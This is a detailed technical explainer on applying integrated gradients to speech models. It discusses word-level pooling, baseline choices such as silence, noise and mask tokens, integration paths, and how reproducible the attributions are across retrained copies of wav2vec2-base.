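The same frame scores rank "bedroom" first when summed over each word and "up" first when averaged. The sum measures the total contribution of a word's audio, and the mean measures its contribution per frame.

Only the sum preserves completeness. In the table, the sums add up to 0.85, but the means add up to 0.093. For this reason, *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which applies IG to text, adds the scores of word pieces to get word scores, which it describes as standard practice. Shen and colleagues instead take the mean over each spoken word to allow for differences in length. There is less reason to do this for text, because a written word rarely has more than a few pieces, whereas a spoken word can have 5 frames or 50.

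If every frame score has an independent random error of size σ, a word with *n* frames has an error of σ√*n* in its sum and σ/√*n* in its mean. The 20-frame "bedroom" then has twice the error of the 5-frame "up" in its sum, but half the error in its mean. Long words are therefore more likely to rank first by chance under the sum, and short words under the mean.

Misplaced boundaries also affect sums and means differently. If the aligner starts "up" three frames late, its sum falls from 0.30 to 0.12, but its mean stays at 0.06. If the aligner adds three frames with scores near zero, the sum stays at 0.30 and the mean falls to about 0.04. WhisperX's late starts therefore distort sums more than means, while boundaries that are too wide distort means more.

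IG scores can also be negative, so scores within one word can cancel. In "bedroom", the first syllable might raise the probability of *bedroom* while the second lowers it by also supporting *washroom*. Suppose a word has four frames at 0.05 and four at −0.05. Its signed sum is 0, the same as for a word that the model ignores. If we add the absolute values instead, the sum is 0.40, the same score as "bedroom" in the table.

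The signed sum is the right measure of a word's net support for a label, and it is the one that preserves completeness. Shen and colleagues keep the signs. Absolute values show how much activity a word's audio caused, but not whether it helped or hurt the label. They also favour long words, because random errors add up with every frame instead of cancelling.

Scores can also cancel within a single frame, when its 512 embedding scores are combined into one. Zeyer and colleagues compared ways of combining such numbers when they used single gradients to locate words. For Whisper-base, the timing error was 75 milliseconds with a measure of overall size that ignores signs and 110 milliseconds with a signed sum. The signed sum needed different settings in the later steps, which may explain part of the difference. The timing error also measures how well the gradient locates a word in time rather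 than how much the word contributed.

### What happens to the pauses

Shen and colleagues discard the parts of the recording that contain no word. In the table, this removes 0.04 of the 0.85, so even the sums no longer account for the whole output.

The loss can be much larger in other tasks. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that distinguishes real from synthetic speech. The paper used Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's activations with its gradients, and averaged the scores over each speech sound and pause. Between 7% and 25% of the attribution fell on non-speech segments, depending on the system that produced the synthetic speech. A list of word scores would have left all of this out. Pauses probably matter less for recognising commands, but a researcher can check this only by scoring them too.

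A stretch of audio that an aligner labels as a pause may also contain speech. Zolkepli examined 32.3 million words of Malaysian speech that a popular CTC tool had aligned with its default settings. The tool left a gap between words at 99.95% or more of the word boundaries. In 85% to 92% of the gaps lasting at least a tenth of a second, a separate speech detector found speech at the midpoint. Discarding these gaps therefore discards parts of words.

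### When a score falls on the wrong word

Even a perfect boundary does not separate two words completely. Speakers start to shape the next sound before they finish the current one, so the end of "the" carries traces of the "b" in "bedroom". If a model uses these traces, "the" will get some credit. This credit correctly shows when the useful sound occurred, but it does not mean that the model relies on the word "the".

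The problem grows when a model relies on the transitions between sounds. For real speech, Taylor and colleagues found that Grad-CAM peaks clustered near the boundaries between speech sounds, typically 10 to 15 milliseconds away. However, they used the Bournemouth Forced Aligner. A 2026 comparison by the Montreal aligner's developers put its mean error for such boundaries at 44 milliseconds on TIMIT. An error that large could easily place a peak on the neighbouring sound. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that transcription and alignment errors can affect their results.

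Fucci and colleagues recommend computing scores for the smallest units first and grouping them into words afterwards. This keeps the frame scores available for inspection. Shen's notebook can plot them as a curve with a red line at the start of each word. If the highest peak is next to a line, moving that boundary by a frame or two and pooling the scores again will show whether the word ranking depends on where the boundary is placed.

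### Models that also receive text

The model in the notebook never receives the transcript. The researcher attaches the label "bedroom" to 20 frames of sound after the model has finished, and the model may not represent those frames as a word. Other systems take text as an input, and IG then scores something different.

*Speaker-Conditioned Hierarchical Modeling for Automated Speech Scoring* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that grades spoken English exams. A speech recogniser transcribes each answer and a text model processes the transcript, while wav2vec 2.0 condenses the whole recording into one vector of 768 numbers. The grading model combines the two. The researchers applied IG with a baseline of zeros and found that the text contributed more than the audio for all six exam questions.

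These scores compare the two inputs and do not measure the contribution of individual spoken words. The model receives the audio as a single vector for the whole answer, so no alignment can divide its score by time. The comparison between text and audio also needs care, because everything in the transcript came from the audio. The recogniser makes a hard choice of words, and gradients do not pass through such choices, so IG cannot trace the text's score back to the audio. Poor pronunciation may cause transcription errors, in which case the transcript carries information about pronunciation that IG attributes to the text.

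If a model took both audio frames and transcript words as input, "bedroom" would get one score for its sound and another for its text. Completeness would apply to all the audio and text scores together. A low score for the sound could mean that the model got the word from the text instead.

Speech language models have a similar complication, because when they write an answer, their inputs include the user's written prompt and the answer so far as well as the audio vectors. The scores for the audio part can still be turned into word scores. Ranjan and colleagues, who use attention instead of IG, map each audio token back to its position in time. But a token covers 40 to 80 milliseconds in the models that Park and colleagues describe, so a word as short as "up" may have only one or two tokens and may share one with "turn".

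The text a model has already written can also carry information from the audio. Cascone and colleagues applied their own method to captions of video clips. In one model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the audio positions supplied 4% of the logit for words that name a sound, such as "crying", while the text already written supplied 35%. Part of that text may have depended on the audio, so the 4% could understate how much the sound mattered. IG would have the same problem if it treated the earlier text as a separate input.

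Some models turn speech into discrete tokens before the language model receives it. SpiritLM, for example, uses the speech encoder HuBERT to convert a recording into tokens from a fixed inventory. IG cannot move gradually from one token to another, so it has to work on the vector the model looks up for each token, as it does with text. Forced alignment can then group the speech tokens into words. IG cannot carry the scores back to the waveform, because choosing a token is another discrete step without a useful gradient.

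Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, studied SpiritLM with causal tracing rather than an attribution method. They gave the model factual prompts such as "The capital of Italy is", added noise to the subject's tokens, and then restored parts of the network's internal state to see which ones brought back the right answer. They located the subject in spoken prompts with CTC-based forced alignment and checked the result by hand. They also used the alignment to group the effects on speech tokens by the matching text tokens, and IG scores could be grouped in the same way.

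The effects were much weaker and more spread out for speech than for text. Modica and colleagues could not tell whether their added noise or the imperfect matching of speech tokens to text tokens contributed to this difference. The same uncertainty would apply to word scores from IG, because a poor match between tokens and words also spreads a word's score over its neighbours.

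## What should stand for the absence of speech?

IG scores divide up the difference between the model's output for the recording and its output for the baseline. A score of 0.40 for "bedroom" means that the word's audio raised the output by 0.40 relative to the baseline. A different baseline can give the word a different score, even with the same model and recording.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline both to carry no signal and to give an output near zero. They explain that an output near zero is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" falls to zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the altered microscope picture. Silence seems to carry no signal, but it does not always give an output near zero.

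In Shen's notebook, the model correctly predicts the location label *none* for the command "Switch the lights on". A silent recording mentions no location either. Suppose the model gives *none* a probability of 0.97 for the command and 0.95 for silence. The IG scores sum to only 0.02, so there is almost nothing to explain relative to silence. To find out why the model did not predict *bedroom*, a researcher needs a baseline that mentions a bedroom, such as "Switch the bedroom lights on". It is worth computing the baseline's output for every label before running IG.

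### What researchers learned from images

The best-known study of the problem, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), used photographs and the image classifier Inception V4. IG ignores the parts of a picture that match the baseline's colour, so replacing black with another single colour only changes which parts it ignores. Zero can also be a meaningful value. In medical data, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for "not measured".

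Sturmfels and colleagues considered several replacements, most of which have a rough counterpart in sound:

| Baseline for an image | Drawback | Counterpart for a waveform |
|---|---|---|
| A single colour | Hides parts of that colour | Silence |
| The most different image possible | Still contains much information about the original | A full-volume signal with the opposite sign at every sample |
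| A blurred copy | Favours fine detail over smooth areas | A muffled copy without high frequencies |
| Random noise | Hides pixels that happen to match the noise | White noise |
| Images from the training data | Needs more computation | Other recordings |

They compared these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the top-scoring pixels and measuring how far the correct label's logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that such a test can favour a baseline that resembles the replacement pixels. They did not name a best baseline.

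### Silence cannot credit a pause

Shen and colleagues use silence as the baseline in all their experiments. For a waveform, silence is a row of zeros, so any sample in the recording that equals zero gets no credit. If a model recognises "You got the joke, right?" by the pause before "right", and the samples in that pause are exactly zero, the scores will not show that the model used the pause.

An invented model with two inputs illustrates the problem. Its output is *s* × (1 − *p*²), where *s* is a sample of speech and *p* is a sample in the pause, so the output depends on both speech in one place and quiet in the other. For the recording *s* = 1 and *p* = 0, the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, IG attributes all of this to *s* and none to *p*, even though loud noise in the pause (*p* = 1) would reduce the output to 0. If the baseline instead has noise in the pause (*s* = 0, *p* =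 1), IG attributes 2/3 to *s* and 1/3 to *p*.

Completeness holds for both baselines, so checking the total doesn't reveal the omission. The credit the pause might have received goes to the speech.

Pauses in ordinary recordings contain faint room noise, so their scores are usually small rather than exactly zero. If samples in the pause have an amplitude of 0.001 and samples in a vowel have 0.1, the average gradient in the pause must be 100 times larger to produce a score of the same size. So a low score for a pause under this baseline is weak evidence that the model ignores the pause.

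### A path of rising volume

Moving along the straight line from a waveform of zeros to the recording only raises the volume. Wav2vec2-base, the model that Shen and colleagues used, is largely insensitive to volume, so most of the change in its output must happen close to silence. The model's published architecture shows how close.

The first layer is a convolution with 512 channels and no bias, meaning that it adds no constant to its output. Let *u*(*t*) be one channel's output at time *t* for the full recording, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the whole recording. Multiplying the recording by α multiplies *u*(*t*), μ and σ by α as well. The next step normalises the channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread:

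α(*u*(*t*) − μ) / √(α²σ² + ε) = *r*(α) × (*u*(*t*) − μ)/σ, where *r*(α) = ασ / √(α²σ² + ε)

The constant ε, which prevents division by zero, is 0.00001. The layer then applies a learned scale and offset that do not depend on volume, so volume affects the rest of the network only through *r*(α). *r*(α) is close to 1 unless ασ is near or below the square root of ε, about 0.003. For a channel with σ = 1, *r* is already 0.95 at 1% of full volume, so nearly all of the change from "silence" to "recording" happens below that volume.

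On the rest of the line the output is almost flat, so *F*(α*x*) ≈ *F*(*x*). Differentiating with respect to α gives

Σᵢ *x*ᵢ × ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ 0

This is a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Single samples can still have large products of input and gradient, but the positive and negative products cancel.

On the flat stretch, where volume makes no difference, the gradient at α*x* is 1/α times the gradient at *x*. If all 50 points of an evenly spaced sum lie on this stretch, the sum is (1/50) × (50/1 + 50/2 + … + 50/50), or about 4.5, times the gradient at the full recording multiplied by the input. This ranks the words in exactly the same order as a single gradient would, so the other 49 gradient computations add no information.

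How much of the change a sum recovers depends on where its points lie. The following figures assume, for simplicity, an output that rises in proportion to *r*(α) for a single channel:

| Channel's standard deviation σ | 50 even steps | 300 even steps | 50 Gauss–Legendre points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 | 3% | 49% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1% | 55% |

Captum's default rule, Gauss–Legendre, places its points more densely near both ends of the line, so it suits this problem far better than the evenly spaced sum in the original paper. A real network combines 512 channels with different values of σ, and its output need not rise in proportion to any of them, so the table shows how large the error could be but doesn't predict it.

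The argument holds only if the path starts from exact zeros and the first convolution has no bias, as in the model that Shen's notebook prints out. The normalisation must also come directly after the convolution and before the activation function, the order Baevski and colleagues describe. A variant of wav2vec 2.0 with a different first layer needs its own analysis.

The completeness check exposes the failure. If the output is 0.85 higher for the recording than for silence, the scores from a sum that misses the steep stretch will add up to nearly 0. Placing more points close to α = 0 corrects the total, but the steep stretch is still an unnatural place to look for explanations. At 1% of full volume, a channel with σ = 1 has reached 95% of its normal size, while a channel with σ = 0.1 has reached 30%. At ordinary volumes both are near 100%, so the later layers rarely receive this imbalance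 between loud and quiet channels from recorded speech.

### Silence as a spectrogram or an embedding

Shen and colleagues create their baseline by converting a silent waveform into a spectrogram or wav2vec 2.0's convolutional embeddings, depending on which they attribute to. An all-zero input does not always represent silence, though it would be easier to create. Radford and colleagues scale Whisper's spectrograms so that values average about zero across the training data. An all-zero spectrogram for Whisper therefore resembles steady sound of average energy.

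Whisper's spectrogram also records the logarithm of the energy. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the software has to set a floor, and a lower floor makes the difference between the recording and "silence" larger. The straight line has a different meaning here too, because halfway between silence and speech, all differences in decibels are half their normal size. If a vowel has a million times the energy of a faint consonant in the recording, it has only a thousand times as much at the midpoint. Along the path from uniform silence to the full recording, loud and quiet sounds are therefore much closer in level than in any normal recording.

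For embeddings, a simple choice is a zero vector in every frame. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so in the limit, zero represents a word of no importance. They acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text network. Nobody has shown that training also tends to give unimportant frames of speech short vectors.

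In wav2vec2-base, the zero embedding also brings back the volume problem. The architecture that Shen prints has another normalisation immediately after the convolutional layers, across the 512 entries of each frame. On a straight line from the zero vector, each frame's embedding grows in length but keeps its direction, and the normalisation removes most of that growth. The embedding of a silent waveform is a better starting point because it generally points in a different direction from the embedding of speech, so the normalised vector changes along the path.

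If the baseline is the embeddings of a silent recording, integrated gradients still gives pauses almost no attribution. A frame in a digitally silent pause has nearly the same embedding as a frame in the silent recording, so its difference from the baseline is close to zero. The exceptions are frames at the edges of the pause, which take in some of the neighbouring speech.

### Noise and average speech

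With a noise baseline, pauses can receive attribution because the recording is quieter than the baseline there. Noise as loud as the speech also avoids the volume problem, because the first layer never receives near-silence. As α increases, the speech gradually becomes louder relative to the noise. The noise has nine times the amplitude of the speech at α = 0.1, and the two are equal at α = 0.5.

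*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies IG to recordings of brain activity, which, like speech, are signals over time. It uses both a zero baseline and a baseline of noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The zero baseline represents a complete absence of signal, while the noise keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its patterns in time. Scores from the noise baseline therefore reflect more of how the signal is arranged and less of its mere presence.

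The level of the noise needs as much thought as its type. Even the faint noise in a recording of an empty room, which a researcher might regard as a more natural silence than a row of zeros, can reach the later layers as a loud hiss. If it gives a first-layer channel of wav2vec2-base a standard deviation of 0.01, the normalisation scales that channel to 95% of full size. Hiss is not neutral in speech, since sounds such as "s" and "f" consist largely of noise.

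A single draw of noise also gives scores near zero wherever it happens to match the recording. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the usual remedy of computing IG for several draws and averaging the scores. The paper adds that there is no reason to think noise gives more meaningful explanations than a black picture, since both are equally foreign to an image model. Speech models trained on noisy recordings may handle noise better, though noise without any speech is still unusual.

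Average speech is a baseline from inside the range of normal recordings. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, used it to explain models that tell real voices from synthetic ones. Each model works on the layers of WavLM, a speech encoder similar to wav2vec 2.0. They averaged every feature over all genuine training recordings and all moments in time:

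μ(*l*, *d*) = (1 / *NT*) × Σₙ Σₜ *H*(*n*, *l*, *t*, *d*)

Here *H*(*n*, *l*, *t*, *d*) is feature *d* of layer *l* at frame *t* of recording *n*, and there are *N* recordings of *T* frames each. The baseline repeats this average in every frame. They computed it separately for each detector, because training had changed WavLM's features differently in each.

Staněk and colleagues rejected a zero vector because an encoder trained only on speech may react to it strangely. They also rejected an average over the whole dataset, which would have included synthetic speech and could have hidden the flaws they were looking for. They thought noise had no useful meaning as a baseline. Their scores show what separates a recording from typical genuine speech, which is the right comparison for a detector.

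Voice commands have no such obvious reference. An average over all training commands includes the sound of "bedroom", "kitchen" and "washroom", so a score would measure how much more the word's audio favours *bedroom* than an average mixture of sounds does. An average of embeddings may not match any possible sound, and no person could produce speech that matches the same vector repeated for two seconds. Frames near the average also score close to zero, even when they matter to the prediction.

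### A trained token for "nothing here"

Some models have learned a symbol for missing input. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the options for text models as a zero vector, the average word embedding, and the vectors for an unknown or a masked word. The mask token replaces hidden words in pre-training, and the model learns to predict them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares it with the padding token, which fills up short texts. The model's output was 0.07 for a baseline of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. With a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40. The mask token comes much closer to the recommended near-zero output, but only in longer inputs.

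Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model's training matters more than the size of its output. If a model was never trained on inputs with missing words, its response to one shows how it extrapolates rather than what the word contributed. Their text model, Steerling-8B, was trained to restore hidden tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the text hidden, so a missing token is a familiar input. They measure a token's importance by masking it and recording the change in the logit, without using integrated gradients.

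Wav2vec 2.0 has a similar vector for speech. In pre-training, Baevski and colleagues replaced stretches covering about half of each recording's frames with one trained vector. This vector would suit a test that hides the frames of a single word, provided that the model still handles masks much as it did before training for the final task. IG would also require inputs that did not occur in pre-training, because its baseline would consist entirely of mask vectors and its path would run through blends of mask and speech. Even Steerling-8B was trained only on tokens that were either hidden or fully present. The argument by Madsen and colleagues thus supports a trained mask as an endpoint for removing words, but gives little support for following a straight line towards it.

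### Many baselines at once

Instead of defending one baseline, a researcher can average over many. Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which takes its baselines from the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues define the score of input *i* as an average over randomly drawn baselines *x′* and positions α:

EGᵢ(*x*) = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

Each draw picks one training example and one position between 0 and 1, and requires computing one gradient. The scores add up to the output for the recording minus the average output for the training examples. For the location label, this compares the recording with a typical command rather than with silence. A pause can receive credit because other recordings contain speech at the same moment.

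Drawing baselines at random slows convergence. With the same number of gradients, the scores of Sturmfels and colleagues came less close to the required total than with a single baseline, because both the baseline and the position along the path were random. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background in images. The equivalent in speech might be the hum of a particular room or microphone, which differs between recordings and so rarely matches its baseline value.

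The midpoint between two recorded commands is both playing at once at half volume. Expected gradients on waveforms therefore explains a command partly by how the model responds to overlapping speakers, which its training data may or may not have included.

A contrasting baseline limits the comparison to one difference. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) run IG on language models between pairs of real inputs with different correct answers, in order to rank the models' internal parts. For the voice assistant, such a pair could be "Turn up the bedroom heat" and "Turn up the kitchen heat". Two natural recordings never match sample by sample, so a researcher might splice "kitchen" into the original recording. If the two words have the same length, every sample outside them is identical in both versions and scores zero. The comparison shows which parts of "bedroom"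 separate it from "kitchen", but it cannot show that the model also uses "heat" to predict the location.

### Inputs that the model has never met

Even when the baseline is sensible, the inputs on the line between it and a normal recording can be strange. Training did not prepare the network for such inputs, so the gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real speech, even though they correctly describe the function it computes. IG weights all points on the line equally, so a stretch with unusually large gradients can outweigh the rest.

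Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) report in *Jacobian Scopes* that this happens in large language models, with zero embeddings as the baseline. About 1% of the way from the baseline to the real text, the gradients were very large and fell mostly on the first few tokens, regardless of their meaning. They link this to attention sinks, which are early positions that receive much of a Transformer's attention whatever their content. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the highest values. They conclude that IG "performs poorly for LLMs".

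Their benchmark gave more mixed results. They removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell, for six models on two tasks. IG did clearly worse than a single gradient multiplied by the input in six of the twelve cases and practically the same in five. In the remaining case, translation with Gemma-3 4B, IG was the best method. When LLaMA-3.2 3B predicted the last word of a passage, one of the six cases where IG did worse, the average fall was 0.69 for IG, 1.12 for the single gradient and 0.23 for random tokens.

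Part of the weakness may come from the computation rather than the path. Liu and colleagues used 20 evenly spaced steps, while other researchers used hundreds for similar models. Their first benchmark point was at 5% of the path, so the benchmark missed the extreme region around 1%. They scored each token by the length of its vector of IG values, which discards the signs, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

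The derivation for wav2vec2-base suggests a further cause that would apply to both kinds of model. A gradient that passes through a normalisation grows as the normalisation's input shrinks, and language models normalise vectors inside every layer. Large gradients near a zero baseline may therefore be a general feature of networks with normalisation. Liu and colleagues did not test speech models, and attention sinks in a speech encoder could look quite different. Their finding is most relevant to speech language models, where a language model of the same general type processes the audio vectors.

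### Other routes from baseline to recording

If the straight line passes through regions where the model's output is erratic, IG can follow a different path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* changes the least important features first. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method avoids these regions by picking the features with the smallest gradients at every step. In an example from *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a photograph of a flower pot, the scores outside the pot were less noisy than with the straight line.

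Because the path now depends on the model, linearity no longer holds in general. Separate runs for the tokens "bed" and "room" may follow different paths, so their scores may not add up to the scores for the whole word's log-probability. A researcher who wants scores for the whole word should add the two log-probabilities first and run the method once on the sum.

Discretised IG, which Sanyal and Ren introduced for text, chooses intermediate points close to the embeddings of real words. The idea extends most naturally to models that use discrete speech tokens, such as SpiritLM, where each point would lie near real speech tokens. The sequence as a whole could still be gibberish, just as a string of real words may not form a sentence.

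Spectral IG, the method of Kim and colleagues, adds broad structure before detail. It treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and splits it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition. The strongest patterns begin to appear first and the weaker ones follow, with some overlap. Kim and colleagues compared the paths by adding pixels to an image in order of their scores, removing them in the same order, and taking the difference in the model's confidence between the two procedures. Higher values are better. These are the results for ImageNet photographs and three classifiers:

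| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Through a generative model's images (Manifold IG) | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Smallest gradients first (Guided IG) | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| From blurred to sharp (Blur IG) | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Strongest patterns first (Spectral IG) | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The choice of path matters, since the best one roughly doubles the straight line's result for two of the classifiers. Surprisingly, Manifold IG does no better than the straight line, even though it uses a generative model to keep intermediate images realistic, which should help if unfamiliar inputs are the main problem. Either its images are not realistic enough or something else, such as the order in which detail appears, accounts for most of the better paths' gains. Blur IG starts from a blurred image instead of a black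 one, so its result combines the effects of the path and the baseline. On photographs of pets, it beat Spectral IG for one of the three classifiers.

For speech, the benefit of Spectral IG depends on the form of the input. A waveform is a matrix with a single row, so it has only one pattern, and the method follows the same straight line as ordinary IG. A spectrogram has many patterns, each a fixed mix of frequencies that rises and falls over time. The path would first add the overall loudness and tone of the utterance and later the details that distinguish similar sounds, though those details may be what separates "bedroom" from "washroom". In a pilot on text classification, Spectral IG came close to ordinary IG only with settings that make its path nearly straight, and Kim and colleagues suggest that its ordering helps mainly with images.

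Changing the path does not change the baseline. Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline among their method's limitations, and they stress that a path that is optimal in their mathematical sense does not guarantee faithful scores. The blind spot for pauses also remains on any path that moves each input steadily from its baseline value to its final value, because an input with the same value at both ends never changes. Spectral IG can avoid this blind spot, since a partly rebuilt spectrogram may contain sound where both the baseline and the recording are silent, but the pause would then receive a score for sound that occurs in neither.

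## Does the method pick the same words when it is repeated?

With a fixed baseline and fixed steps, IG returns the same scores every time it is run on the same model and recording, so repeating the run is not a useful test of its reliability. Shen and colleagues instead retrained the model several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They then checked whether IG highlighted the same parts of each recording in every copy of the model.

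### Nine copies of one model

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model wav2vec2-base, meaning that they continued its training on labelled recordings. They used Fluent Speech Commands for the intent tasks (action, object and location). To train it to identify the speaker and the speaker's gender, they used 12,040 recordings of 40 people from Common Voice, a public collection of speech from volunteers. They expected intent to depend mostly on particular words, and the other two tasks on lower-level properties of the sound.

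They trained nine copies for each task. The convolutional layers stayed fixed, so all nine copies turn a recording into the same embeddings and differ only in what happens afterwards. The copies were almost always right, and they almost always gave the same answer. Fleiss' κ measures this agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Over all test recordings it was at least 0.98 for every task, but it was lower for the recordings that at least one copy got wrong:

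| Task | Accuracy | κ, recordings that at least one copy got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.9% | 0.36 |
| Speaker | 99.0% | 0.68 |
| Action | 99.7% | 0.52 |
| Object | 99.9% | 0.60 |
| Location | 99.9% | 0.59 |

The last column leaves out every recording that all nine copies got right, which pushes κ down.

Shen and colleagues compared IG with three other attribution methods. Saliency uses the plain gradient at the recording. Feature ablation silences one piece of the input at a time and records how the output changes. LIME silences random combinations of pieces and fits a simple model to the outputs. They applied all four methods to waveforms, spectrograms and convolutional embeddings, with silence as the baseline wherever a method needs one. They compared the raw scores, the scores pooled into 20-millisecond frames, and the mean score of each word.

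They assume that copies of the model that share a starting point and reach near-perfect accuracy rely on comparable parts of a recording. If so, a reliable method should highlight the same parts for all nine copies.

### Inter-seed agreement

To compare two copies *i* and *j*, Shen and colleagues take the top-scoring 20% of each recording and count how much of it the copies share:

ISA(*i*, *j*) = (1/*N*) × Σₙ |*T*ᵢₙ ∩ *T*ⱼₙ| / |*T*ᵢₙ|

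Here *T*ᵢₙ is the set of top-scoring parts of recording *n* for copy *i*, and *N* is the number of test recordings. Nine copies form 36 pairs, so each condition in the study has 36 values of inter-seed agreement (ISA).

"Turn up the bedroom heat" has five words, so the top 20% is a single word and the agreement for this recording is either 0 or 1. Suppose one copy gives "bedroom" 0.40 and "up" 0.38, and another copy gives them 0.38 and 0.40. The agreement is 0, although the scores are nearly identical. If two copies both rank "bedroom" first, the agreement is 1, even if their scores for all the other words differ. If the rankings were random, the two top words would match one time in five.

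The same recording might have 110 frames, of which the top 20% is 22. Two random selections of 22 frames share 22 × 22 / 110 = 4.4 frames on average, which again gives an agreement of 0.2. The chance level is higher for very short commands, because a top set must contain at least one word. For "Lights on", two random rankings pick the same word half the time. To account for this, Shen and colleagues shuffle the scores within each recording and recompute ISA, which gives the chance level for the same data.

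### Pooling into words does not help

Without pooling, ISA stayed below 0.6 for most combinations of method and input. IG was generally the most repeatable of the four methods, but its ISA did not exceed 0.5 for most tasks. On 110 frames, an ISA of 0.5 means that two copies share 11 of their top 22 frames. IG did best on gender with convolutional embeddings, where its median ISA was about 0.7, but ISA varied widely between pairs of copies. LIME was barely above the shuffled scores in most cases.

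Pooling the embedding scores into frames or words did not change this pattern, which surprised Shen and colleagues because averaging should smooth out small variations. On the intent tasks, word-level ISA did not exceed 0.6 for any method. For five-word commands, that would mean the top word is the same for two copies at most six times in ten.

Agreement was much higher, but only on the intent tasks, when feature ablation and LIME silenced whole words using the boundaries from forced alignment. Results for location were less repeatable than those for action and object, perhaps because several words in a command can indicate the location. For gender and speaker, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

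Shen and colleagues say the scores are low because sound is redundant, so the gradient for each sample or frame, or the effect of altering it, is small and noisy. Intent depends on specific words, and only silencing those words changes the output, so the copies can't differ much in which words they use. Clues to a speaker's identity or gender are spread over the whole utterance, and each copy may use different ones.

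The noise explanation fits the frame scores better than the word scores. If each frame had its own independent error, averaging the 20 frames of "bedroom" would shrink the error to 22% of its size, and averaging the 5 frames of "up" would shrink it to 45%. Agreement should then have been clearly higher for words than for frames. It was not, so the differences between copies probably extend over whole words. Averaging gives short words noisier scores than long ones, which may have added to the disagreement, and Shen and colleagues do not report results for summed scores. They also do not report the number of IG steps or the completeness gap, so some of the disagreement could be numerical error.

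### How much agreement comes for free?

The shuffled level of 0.2 is too low a reference for an ISA of 0.5, because shuffling destroys a pattern that all copies share. With silence as the baseline, IG gives pauses scores near zero in every copy. If 77 of the 110 frames contain speech and all 22 top frames come from these, two random selections would agree at a rate of 22/77, or 0.29. Any other property that raises a frame's score in every copy, such as a large distance from the silent embedding, would raise this rate further.

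A stricter test compares a trained model with one that has not learned the task. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) did this for text in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, using four datasets and four pretrained language models. For each of the 16 combinations, they first trained two classifiers from different random starting weights and measured the overlap between their top 25% of tokens with Jaccard similarity, the number of shared tokens divided by the number in either set. For IG, the similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.82 and averaged 0.56. When they compared a trained classifier with one whose final layers still had random weights, the average was almost as high, at 0.50.

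Much of the agreement between trained text models therefore had little to do with what they had learned about the task. For SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, the two averages were 0.65 and 0.29, so its agreement depended far more on training. Shen and colleagues did not make this comparison for speech, so we cannot tell how much of an ISA of 0.5 comes from the task and how much from the recording and the shared pretrained network.

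The results for pooling are also different in text, where *More Than Words* (2021) found that scores for whole sentences were often more repeatable than scores for tokens. In one comparison, the top quarter of sentences was identical for two equivalent models in 53% of cases. On one dataset, drawn from Wikipedia, token scores were more repeatable. A short text may have only one sentence in its top quarter, so these figures depend on the length of the text, just as ISA depends on the length of a command.

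### Equal accuracy, different cues

The assumption that equally accurate copies use comparable cues can fail. Let *a* and *b* be two neighbouring frames that are always equal in recorded speech. One copy outputs *a*, another outputs *b*, and a third outputs their average. All three behave identically on every recording. For *a* = *b* = 1 and a baseline of zero, IG gives them different scores:

| Model's output | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Sum |
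|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (*a* + *b*)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is correct for its own model. An ISA of 0 between the first two models would reflect a difference between the models, not a fault in IG. It also wouldn't violate implementation invariance, because that axiom applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input, including inputs where *a* and *b* differ.

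Adding the two frame scores removes the difference, but words can be redundant in the same way. If every heating request in a dataset concerns the bedroom, one copy of the model may predict *bedroom* from "bedroom" and another from "heat". Both would pass a test with the same kinds of requests, but their word scores would differ.

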